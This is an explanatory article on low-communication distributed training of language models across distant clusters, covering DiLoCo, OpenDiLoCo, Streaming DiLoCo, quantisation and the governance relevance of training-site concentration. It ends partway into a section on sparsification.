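# Low-communication distributed training across geographically dispersed commercial clusters

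## Why has frontier training needed one large cluster?

Low-communication training is a family of methods for training a single AI model on computers in several distant places, connected by ordinary long-distance networks. The computers work independently for long stretches and occasionally exchange compressed updates. The best-known method, DiLoCo, dates from 2023, and several start-ups have since used it and related methods to train models over the public internet. For most of the history of large language models, developers instead put all the chips for a training run in one place.

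Governments have an interest in training being concentrated at one site, because a site that draws as much power as a city is hard to overlook. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing AI developers use, says in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI rely on this concentration. A treaty that limited training would rely on it too. How far the new methods reduce the need for a single site depends on what data the chips have to exchange, and how often.

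### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is a number that measures how poorly these predictions match the text that actually followed, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

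Training proceeds in steps. The chips take a batch, which is a fixed quantity of tokens, and run it through the model to get predictions and a loss (the forward pass). They then work back through the same calculation to find the gradient (the backward pass). The gradient holds one number for each parameter, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Finally an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes, shifts every parameter a little. In its simplest form the rule is

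$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the size of the move.

The gradient has one number per parameter, so a model with 671 billion parameters has a gradient of 671 billion numbers. The steps must run in order because each gradient depends on the parameters from the previous step. More chips can make a step faster, but they cannot run consecutive steps at the same time. Every chip therefore needs the result of each step before it can begin the next, which is why training has needed fast links.

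### How much arithmetic a run takes

The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a model with $N$ parameters and a training text of $D$ tokens, a good approximation is

$$C = 6ND$$

The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token: one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes twice as many, bringing the total to 6. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens, which took $6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so $N$ in the formula counts only the parameters in use, but the gradient that the chips exchange still covers the whole model.

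Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI puts at about $2 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak computing power that goes into useful training work, and 30% is a common planning figure for large runs.

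At 30% utilisation, a single H100 would need about three years to train INTELLECT-1 and about 27,000 years to train xAI's Grok 4, which used an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Training runs rarely last longer than six months because by then the hardware and software may be obsolete, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would take roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, all working on the same chain of steps.

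### Three ways to divide the work

A model is a stack of layers, each made up mostly of a few very large tables of parameters (matrices) that multiply the numbers from the layer below. Developers can split each layer across chips, put different layers on different chips, or copy the whole model.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer, so each chip holds a slice of every matrix. The chips have to combine their partial results after every one or two multiplications before any of them can continue, which requires hundreds of exchanges in a single training step. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links available, commonly among the eight chips of one machine. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) gives the bandwidth of those links (Nvidia's NVLink) as 900 gigabytes per second for each H100, compared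 with 100 gigabytes per second over the InfiniBand network between machines. Both figures combine traffic in both directions.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers among groups of chips, with each group passing its output to the group that holds the next layers. The groups communicate only at these handovers, so the slower links between machines suffice. The chips holding the lower layers sit idle while a batch is in the upper layers, unless the developer splits the batch into small pieces and feeds them in one after another. Wider layers reduce traffic relative to computation, because computation grows with the square of a layer's width and traffic grows only in proportion to the width.

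In data parallelism each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. The replicas then average their gradients. With $M$ replicas and equal shares,

$$g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m$$

is exactly the gradient that one giant machine would have computed on the whole batch, so the model loses nothing in quality. The replicas communicate just once per step, which makes data parallelism the obvious candidate for stretching a run between distant sites. The trouble is the size of that one exchange, which carries the whole gradient.

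Large runs combine the three. The developers of Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, used 64 replicas, each with its stack in 8 stages and each stage spread over 8 chips, or $64 \times 8 \times 8 = 4{,}096$ chips in all. Epoch AI explains the mixture by the way the costs grow. The traffic from each method rises roughly in line with the number of parts it creates, while the number of chips rises with the product of all three, so a moderate amount of each is cheaper than a great deal of one. (Mixtures of experts allow a fourth division, with different experts on different chips, and this too requires communication in every layer.)

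### A 5,000-year training run

Epoch AI works out what ordinary data parallelism would mean over home internet lines. The example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and batches of 63 million tokens. Dividing the tokens by the batch size gives about 235,000 updates. At each update a replica has to send a gradient and receive one back, at 32 bits per number, over a line that carries 60 megabits per second (60 Mbps):

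$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 716{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

At 8 days each, 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years, even with infinitely fast chips.

A home line is of course a poor stand-in for what a commercial data centre can buy. The same formula gives these times for faster lines, again with nothing allowed for the arithmetic:

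| Line speed | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 60 Mbps (home upload) | 8 days | 5,000 years |
| 10 gigabits per second (business internet) | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| 100 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | 3 years |
| 1 terabit per second | 43 seconds | 117 days |

So for a model of this size, plain data parallelism between sites starts to look practical at around a terabit per second. Links that fast exist, and large companies lay dedicated fibre between their own data centres, but a normal internet connection is far slower.

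Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a workshop paper on AI governance, show how the same problem leaves chips idle. If a batch takes 4 seconds to process and synchronising over the internet takes 60, the chips work for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. If they reach 30% of their peak speed while working, utilisation over the whole run is below 2%. A developer would need about sixteen times as many chips to do the same arithmetic in the same time, assuming the extra chips did not slow synchronisation further.

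Larger batches reduce the number of updates a run needs, but they help only up to a point. Beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens in a batch add little to the accuracy of the gradient, so the extra compute brings almost no gain. It is uncertain how fast this limit rises as models grow, and the answer greatly affects how large an efficient run can be, even at a single site. Under cautious assumptions, Epoch AI calculated that three-month runs above about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP would lose efficiency because moving data would take longer than arithmetic. With a more generous scaling rule for batches, the threshold in the same model was about a hundred times higher.

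The remaining options are to make fewer exchanges for the same number of steps, or to make each exchange smaller. DiLoCo makes fewer exchanges by letting each replica take many steps on its own, while compression makes each exchange smaller. Either way, the averaged gradient is no longer exactly what a single machine would have computed, so the model may be worse.

These calculations describe pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Later phases can be easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Kryś and colleagues note that a machine that only produces attempts can send back the text and scores instead of gradients. It still needs an updated copy of the model from time to time.

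### Delay, failures and power

Adding bandwidth, the amount of data a line can carry per second, doesn't remove the delay between sites, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of glass fibre. Under tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across chips, Epoch AI counts 480 consecutive exchanges per step for a model with 120 layers and assumes 9 microseconds for each. A signal covers less than 2 kilometres of fibre in that time. Between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, the 480 exchanges would add 2.4 seconds of waiting to every step, compared with about 4 milliseconds inside a site, which rules out splitting layers between sites. Data parallelism, which gives each site a copy of the model, is still possible because it waits only once per step, so distance hardly slows it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that a signal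 crosses even a 4,800-kilometre network in 24 milliseconds.

Failures are also easier to handle at a single site. In a run with tens of thousands of chips, some will fail, and in ordinary data parallelism every replica waits for the slowest, so a broken connection between two sites can hold up both. Long links add more places where things can break and make it harder to save checkpoints, the copies of the model from which a run restarts after a fault. Each additional site also needs its own skilled staff, materials and permits for construction and maintenance. Epoch AI lists most of these drawbacks as engineering judgements, without failure rates, so they are better read as reasons a developer might prefer one site than as limits on using several. The essay adds that scattered sites can run only training methods that need little communication, while a single site can run any method, including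 future ones that need a lot.

The main difficulty with a single site is finding enough power in one place. The head of the utility NextEra said in 2024 that some locations in the United States can readily support one gigawatt, but that five gigawatts would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than it promised. Several sites of a few hundred megawatts each are easier to place, since they can go near power stations with spare capacity. Epoch AI nonetheless expected, in October 2025, that companies would secure the largest sites they could and link several only when they had no other option.

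### The largest sites and the largest runs

AI companies have so far found a lot of power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database of large sites built from satellite images and permits, was last updated on 23 November 2026. The largest site it lists is SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The record in September 2024 was 100,000 H100-equivalents. The next largest sites by computing power are OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1,019,000, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, with 818,000.

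These are estimates, and they change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. Epoch AI also warns that about one in five power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. A large site may also run many jobs at once, so its size does not equal the size of a training run. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

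Less is publicly known about training runs. The largest published estimate is for Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited it in September as Epoch AI's highest figure, and Epoch AI was still using Grok 4 as its example of the frontier that December. No comparable estimate has been found for the closed models of 2026, whose developers do not publish compute figures. Some of the 2025 estimates are little more than informed guesses. For example, Epoch AI labels its estimate of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "Speculative".

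All of Colossus 2, running at 30% utilisation for 100 days, could perform about $7.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, some fifteen times the compute used to train Grok 4. It is unknown whether anyone has made a run of that size, but using Grok 4 to represent the frontier probably makes a smaller run look closer to the frontier than it is.

### One coordinator or many contributors

Training across several places can mean that one party uses several of its own sites or that many parties contribute from different places, and writers often use the same words for both. Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by the number of places and the number of parties. xAI trained Grok 3 alone in one place, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres under its own control, and INTELLECT-1 drew on many contributors in many places.

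In multi-site training, as with GPT-4.5, one organisation decides what each site does. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training, but they concede that every large run is distributed over many chips, so "multi-site" is clearer. In decentralised training, as with INTELLECT-1, independent contributors bring their own hardware, usually over the internet. The pure form has no central coordinator, and contributors check one another's work cryptographically. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol had fully reached that form by mid-2025. Epoch AI's essays use "decentralized" for both arrangements, even when a single company runs a dozen power-intensive campuses.

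In multi-site training, a company can lay fibre between its own sites, install matching chips and keep everything running until the end of the run. A decentralised run by volunteers has to cope with home connections, mixed hardware and contributors who leave halfway through. A state that pooled scattered civilian clusters would fall between the two. The chips would belong to many firms and might be of several kinds, as in a decentralised run, but one authority would assign the work and could oblige the sites to stay. In engineering terms, this is much closer to multi-site training, except that the state would inherit whatever links the clusters already had.

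## How does DiLoCo train one model at several distant sites?

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is a form of data parallelism in which the replicas exchange results every few hundred steps instead of every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) described the method in *DiLoCo* and tested it on small language models at Google DeepMind. Each site trains its replica much as it would any other model, splitting it over many chips if necessary. A site therefore still needs fast internal links and enough chips to train the whole model, but with $M$ sites, each needs only about $1/M$ of the run's chips.

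### One round of training

At the start every site receives the same model and its own portion of the training text. Training then repeats one round, called an outer step, many times:

1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters.
2. Each site takes $H$ inner steps on its own data without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its final parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences. The result is the outer gradient.
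4. An outer optimiser uses the outer gradient to update the shared parameters.
5. Every site receives the new parameters and discards its own.

The inner steps use AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. The plain rule from the previous section, $\theta - \eta g$, has two weaknesses. A gradient computed from one batch is noisy, and some parameters have much larger gradients than others. AdamW therefore keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

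$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Using $m$ instead of $g$ smooths out noise. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes step sizes more even, so a parameter with consistently large gradients doesn't move much further than the rest. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the formula omits a correction that matters only in the first steps. The factor $1-\eta\lambda$ shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which discourages extreme values. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proposed applying this shrinkage directly to the parameters instead of adding it to the loss.

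The running averages $m$ and $v$ never leave the site. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising them too, which tripled the traffic and brought no significant improvement.

After $H$ inner steps, site $m$ has moved from the shared parameters $\theta^{(t-1)}$ to its own $\theta_m^{(t)}$. The outer gradient is

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_m^{(t)}\right)$$

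It is positive where parameters fell on average, so that subtracting it moves the shared model the way the sites went.

The outer optimiser is Nesterov momentum. Momentum keeps a fading sum of past outer gradients, $b$. If several rounds in a row push a parameter the same way, the sum grows and the parameter moves faster, while pushes in opposite directions cancel. Nesterov's variant gives the newest outer gradient some extra weight. Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs*, write DiLoCo's outer step in this form:

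$$b^{(t)} = \mu\, b^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \gamma\left(\mu\, b^{(t)} + \Delta^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the outer learning rate and $\mu$ sets how slowly old outer gradients fade. Douillard and colleagues settled on $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\mu = 0.9$. They also tried plain gradient descent and Adam (AdamW's predecessor) as outer optimisers, but both did worse.

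Each exchange sends as much data as in ordinary data parallelism, so all the saving comes from exchanging less often. In the earlier example of DeepSeek-V3 on a 10-gigabit line, exchanging every 500 steps ($H = 500$) would leave 470 exchanges and cut their total time from 32 years to about 23 days. This assumes that a model this large can tolerate $H = 500$ without needing more steps. Compressing the data and overlapping exchanges with computation can reduce the delay further.

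### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter, with value 1.00, and two sites train it. After $H$ inner steps one site has reached 0.90 and the other 0.94. The outer gradient is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1.00-0.90) + (1.00-0.94)\right] = 0.08$$

With an outer learning rate of 1 and no momentum, the new shared value is $1.00 - 0.08 = 0.92$, the average of 0.90 and 0.94. With an outer learning rate of 0.7, it is $1.00 - 0.7 \times 0.08 = 0.944$, a smaller change than either site made.

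Momentum changes this a good deal. The fading sum starts at zero, so after the first round $b = 0.08$, and with $\mu = 0.9$ the new value is

$$1.00 - 0.7\,(0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.08) = 1.00 - 0.1064 = 0.8936$$

The shared parameter has now moved further than it did at either site, and both sites restart from 0.8936. If the next outer gradient is again 0.08, the sum grows to $0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.152$ and the parameter falls by $0.7\,(0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.08) \approx 0.152$, to about 0.742. If the second outer gradient is zero, the parameter still falls by about 0.045 because the sum includes part of the first round's outer gradient.

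If the outer gradient stayed constant, the updates would level off at $\gamma/(1-\mu) = 7$ times the gradient's size. A real parameter wouldn't keep moving in one direction, because the outer gradient shrinks and changes sign as the parameter nears a good value. Still, momentum can make the updates larger than an outer learning rate of 0.7 suggests.

### Where the method comes from

DiLoCo's basic idea came from training on phones. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) wanted to learn from private data, such as typed messages, without collecting it. In their method, federated averaging, a server sends the current model to randomly selected phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages the returned models. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication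 than exchanging gradients at every step. In one simulation with 10 million social media posts, grouped by author, a next-word model reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 rounds when exchanging gradients.

Every round of DiLoCo begins with identical copies of the model because averaging the parameters of separately trained models can fail if they start out different. Two networks can do the same job with very different parameters, and the average of those parameters may be useless. McMahan and colleagues tested this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points gave a bad model, but when both started from the same point and trained on different data, the average was better than either. In another test, on Shakespeare's plays, progress stalled or reversed when the copies trained separately for very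 long before being averaged.

In local SGD, several machines separately run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain rule $\theta - \eta g$ with gradients from random batches, and occasionally average their parameters. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proves that, with enough steps, $M$ machines make progress $M$ times as fast as one, even with far fewer exchanges than steps. The proof covers only bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point. A language model's loss doesn't have that shape, so the result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee the same speedup for language models.

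The cost of waiting shows up if the inner steps follow the plain rule. The outer gradient is then

$$\Delta = \eta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_{m,h}$$

where $g_{m,h}$ is the gradient at site $m$ in inner step $h$. Data parallelism would add up gradients in just the same way, except that in each step all $M$ gradients would belong to the same parameters. In local SGD each site computes gradients at the point it has drifted to. Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, give an error bound for bowl-shaped losses in which the term due to drift shrinks with $H^{1/3}$ and with the number of rounds to the power $2/3$. For a fixed total number of steps, doubling $H$ halves the number of rounds, so that term grows by about a quarter. The penalty for exchanging half as often is real, but it is mild.

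The outer optimiser came from treating averaging as a gradient step. Replacing the shared model with the average of the sites' models is the same as subtracting the average change with a learning rate of 1, as in the example that gave 0.92. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Adaptive Federated Optimization* that any optimiser can therefore use the average change in place of a gradient. *SlowMo* (2019) had already added a momentum step after each period of local training, which improved results in image classification and translation.

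Douillard and colleagues use AdamW for the inner steps and Nesterov momentum for the outer step, with hundreds of inner steps between exchanges. They list one earlier method that used Nesterov momentum in the outer step, but its developers had tested it on a one-layer network with two replicas and an exchange every 20 steps. A large 2021 study of image classifiers found that quality fell at 16 replicas even when they synchronised every 8 steps.

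Particular settings turn DiLoCo back into simpler methods:

| Settings | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| $H = 1$, plain inner and outer steps, $\gamma = 1$ | Ordinary data parallelism |
| $H > 1$, plain inner and outer steps, $\gamma = 1$ | Local SGD, or federated averaging |
| One round only, plain outer step, $\gamma = 1$ | Separate training with a single final averaging |
| $M = 1$ | Training at one site with an added outer optimiser |

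The first row follows from the formula for $\Delta$. With one inner step, $\Delta$ is $\eta$ times the averaged gradient, so subtracting it gives the same update as data parallelism. $H$ therefore sets how often the sites communicate, from every step when $H = 1$ to almost never when $H$ is very large.

### The 2023 experiment

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They trained one copy in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then made 8 replicas and trained them for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps each. Each replica processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. By the $6ND$ formula, the whole run took roughly $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about one two-millionth of the estimated compute for Grok 4.

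They report quality as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, measured on text outside the training set. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Times in the table leave out communication:

| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Compute and data | Time | Exchanges | Perplexity |
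|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Synchronous, with a batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | Every step | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 8× | 1× | Every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

With the same data and compute, DiLoCo did slightly better than synchronous training while communicating 500 times less often. However, Douillard and colleagues tuned the outer optimiser but not the inner settings, so the synchronous run used a learning rate chosen for a batch one-eighth the size. Better tuning might have closed the gap. Later studies tuned both methods and tested larger models.

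DiLoCo also had an outer optimiser, which the synchronous run lacked. When Douillard and colleagues applied DiLoCo to a single replica, which has nothing to communicate, it learned faster and reached a lower final perplexity than AdamW alone. Defazio and colleagues also found that single-replica DiLoCo needed up to 6% fewer steps than AdamW to reach the same loss on a model with 160 million parameters. So some of the advantage probably comes from the outer momentum, which a developer with one large site could also use. Defazio and colleagues say that the reasons for DiLoCo's effectiveness "remain poorly understood". Researchers are still studying the outer step, for example in *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026).

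The last row of the table gives the better comparison for efficiency. A single replica trained for eight times as many steps used the same compute as DiLoCo and reached a perplexity of 14.72, but took eight times as long. Douillard and colleagues attribute the difference to batch size. They argue that each outer step combines updates from so many tokens that it acts like an oversized batch, and the extra tokens help less than they would in sequence. The returns from adding replicas fell quickly, possibly for the same reason. Perplexity was 15.18 with 4 replicas, 15.02 with 8, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64, although 64 replicas used eight times the compute of 8.

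### Rarer exchanges, unlike data and lost messages

Douillard and colleagues tried six synchronisation intervals, with $H$ between 50 and 2,000. Synchronising more often generally gave a better model, but the differences were small. At $H = 1{,}000$, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than at $H = 50$, with one-twentieth of the communication. Going below 500 gained little, so they used 500 in their other experiments.

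Sites might also hold different kinds of text. To test this, the researchers sorted the training data into clusters of similar passages, gave each replica its own cluster, and compared the result with a run on randomly shuffled data. The shuffled run learned faster at first, but the two finished almost level, at 15.08 for shuffled data and 15.02 for clustered data, which is the figure from the main experiment. Because the clusters differed in size, the researchers gave replicas with larger clusters more weight in the average.

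They then simulated unreliable connections by discarding each replica's outer gradient with a set probability. A replica whose gradient was discarded kept training from its own parameters for another 500 steps. Even when half of all gradients were discarded and the replicas trained on dissimilar data, final perplexity was only 2.1% higher than with perfect communication, though learning was less stable. The affected replicas kept computing, so the test represents a broken link rather than a site that shuts down.

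A separate test varied the number of sites during training. Some runs began with 4 replicas and finished with 8, or the reverse, and others moved gradually between 1 and 8. The final quality depended on the total compute and hardly at all on when it was available. When a site leaves, the run loses that site's chips, but the other sites can continue training. This is useful for anyone relying on clusters that other people own and use for other jobs.

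All these results come from models of at most 400 million parameters. The researchers noted that the leading models of the time were about a thousand times larger. They expected the method to work better at larger sizes, because averaging seemed to interfere less with larger models, but they had not tested this. They also assumed that all replicas run at the same speed. The machines were not necessarily in the same region, but the researchers did not report a timed run over slow long-distance links.

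### OpenDiLoCo

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) of Prime Intellect, the company that later trained INTELLECT-1, rebuilt DiLoCo as open-source software in *OpenDiLoCo*. They first repeated the main DiLoCo experiment with a slightly different 150-million-parameter model, training it from random parameters for 88,000 steps. DiLoCo with 8 replicas and $H = 500$ matched but did not beat synchronous training with the same compute, reaching a perplexity of 13.73 against 13.68. A single replica reached 16.17.

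DiLoCo learned more slowly at first and caught up with synchronous training only at the end of the run. Halfway through, at 44,000 steps, the 8-replica model was clearly worse than its synchronous counterpart, and Jaghouar and colleagues considered 4 replicas the better choice for a run of that length.

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse result for a model of about 550 million parameters, trained with 8 replicas and $H = 100$. The DiLoCo model finished pretraining with a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the synchronous model's, whereas the gap in OpenDiLoCo's replication was under 0.01. After further training for conversation, the DiLoCo model scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing on a test with four options per question, while the synchronous model scored 33%. Switching to synchronous training after pretraining did not repair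 the damage.

Acker and colleagues suspect that letting sites train separately for long periods distorts the model in ways that perplexity doesn't reveal. Their test can't really establish this, because the DiLoCo model already had a worse loss before the later training began. The test was also a single small, short run, and OpenDiLoCo's slow start would hurt such a run most. Even so, most DiLoCo studies compare only loss or perplexity, so they don't show how well their models would do after fine-tuning.

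Jaghouar and colleagues next trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters, using 4 replicas and a batch four times larger than before. Synchronous training reached a perplexity of 10.52. DiLoCo reached 10.76 with $H = 125$ (2% higher) and 11.14 with $H = 500$ (6% higher). They attribute the weaker result at $H = 500$ to the larger batches, because the replicas processed four times as many tokens between exchanges as in the 150-million-parameter test. The same number of steps between exchanges can thus work for one run and be too many for another.

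The long-distance run used four replicas of this model, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, each on a machine with eight H100 chips. The connections between them carried 127 to 935 megabits per second. With $H = 500$, the replicas trained separately for about 67.5 minutes and then spent 300 seconds averaging their changes, so communication took 6.9% of the time. Sending each number in 16 bits instead of 32 halved the traffic with no noticeable loss of quality. The machines exchanged data directly with one another, without a central server.

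The chips were busy for 90–95% of the run, measured as time spent working, not as a share of peak speed. They were idle for part of the remaining time because the machines had the same AI chips but different processors and memory, and the fastest had to wait for the slowest after every 500 steps. A pool of clusters with different generations of chips would have larger gaps in speed. Douillard and colleagues had suggested merging without waiting as the next step, and later versions of the method include *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

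## How is the remaining traffic between sites cut or hidden?

In OpenDiLoCo's long-distance run, each exchange took 300 seconds for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would have about 900 times as much to send. If a model has $N$ parameters and the sites exchange $b$ bits per parameter every $H$ steps of $s$ seconds each, the average traffic at one site is about

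$$\frac{2Nb}{Hs} \text{ bits per second}$$

The factor of 2 covers the outer gradient that the site sends and the average that it gets back. (Sites that compute the average among themselves, without a server, may each send and receive up to twice as much.)

Training a model with one trillion parameters and 10-second steps needs 6.4 terabits per second (Tbps) under data parallelism with 32-bit numbers ($b = 32$, $H = 1$). Synchronizing every 100 steps cuts this to 64 gigabits per second (Gbps), and using 4-bit numbers cuts it further to 8 Gbps, or 4 Gbps in each direction. A 10-gigabit business line could carry that. But if a site doubles its chips and halves its step time, its traffic doubles.

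### Bursts and idle chips

The original DiLoCo needs more than the average bandwidth because it leaves the line unused during each interval and then sends everything at once while the chips wait. In the 8 Gbps example, a site computes for 1,000 seconds and then exchanges 8 terabits. At 8 Gbps, the exchange takes another 1,000 seconds, so the chips work only half the time. To keep them working 95% of the time, the exchange has to finish in about 53 seconds, which requires about 150 Gbps, or 19 times the average.

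Sites can avoid a burst of traffic by spreading the exchange over the interval between synchronizations, and they can avoid waiting by computing while the data is in transit. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does both and also uses fewer bits for each number sent.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers and synchronises each fragment on its own schedule. With $H = 100$ and two fragments, one fragment might synchronise at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Every parameter still goes 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic is the same, but each burst is smaller. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so each burst is one eighth the size.

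The sites keep training every layer between exchanges. An alternative method freezes the layers that are not due for the next exchange, which wastes most of the computation. When Douillard and colleagues tried freezing layers in a model with 500 million parameters, the loss rose by 20%.

To hide the exchange, a site sends a fragment and carries on training. The average arrives a few steps later, by which time the site has changed its own copy of the fragment, so it blends the two:

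$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{local}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{shared}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the site would discard the work it did on that fragment while waiting, and with $\alpha = 1$ it would ignore the other sites. An even blend ($\alpha = 0.5$) worked well. Delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, but the researchers recommend at most 5 because longer delays hardly reduced idle time further in their simulations. With 10-second steps, a 5-step delay gives each fragment 50 seconds to travel, so the time light takes to pass through the fibre is negligible.

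Two sites can also receive their updates after different delays. In a test where one site received its update after one step and the other after up to five, the loss barely changed. This would help sites with different chips. In OpenDiLoCo's run, such sites had to wait for the slowest machine after every 500 steps.

### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation means rounding each number so that it takes fewer bits. Streaming DiLoCo uses 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the size, which can only be a power of two. A site would therefore send a change of either 0.26 or 0.30 as 0.25. Sites round only what they send, and still compute gradients and add up the received values at 32 bits. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality from this, even in a model with a billion parameters.

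They also simulated how fast a line each improvement would need. For a model with 100 billion parameters, steps of 4.9 seconds and $H = 100$ for every version of DiLoCo, these speeds keep the chips computing 95% of the time:

| Method | Line speed needed |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 391 Gbps |
| Original DiLoCo | 49 Gbps |
| With fragments | 11 Gbps |
| With fragments and overlap | 5.2 Gbps |
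| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers | 1.1 Gbps |

The last figure is plausible because the traffic formula gives 0.8 Gbps in each direction for the same case. The simulation covers only the links between sites and assumes nothing inside a site slows training. In a similar simulation of DeepSeek-V3, the full method needed about 4 Gbps to keep the chips almost always busy, compared with 1 Tbps for data parallelism.

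The training experiments used much smaller models. To train a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens with two replicas, data parallelism exchanged 441 terabytes and reached a final loss of 2.67, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes and reached 2.66. The longer interval between exchanges accounts for a factor of 100 in the 400-fold saving, and the shorter numbers account for a factor of 4, which implies that the data-parallel run used 16-bit numbers. The researchers estimated that training over a 1 Gbps line would take 109 hours with data parallelism and 0.88 hours with Streaming DiLoCo. With an infinitely fast line, both would take 0.67 hours.

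With ten times as many tokens, both methods reached a loss of 2.45. Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher than the other method on two question-answering tests and 2.3 percentage points lower on a third. This is more reassuring than Acker and colleagues' nanochat experiment, but these models were not fine-tuned. The loss gap also shrank as models grew, from 0.05 at 35 million parameters to 0.01 at 4 billion, the largest size tested.

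### Sending only the largest changes

Quantisation needs at least one bit per parameter, but a site can also leave most parameters out of the message, which is called sparsification. In the most common form, top-k, the site sends only the $k$ largest changes in each block of parameters.

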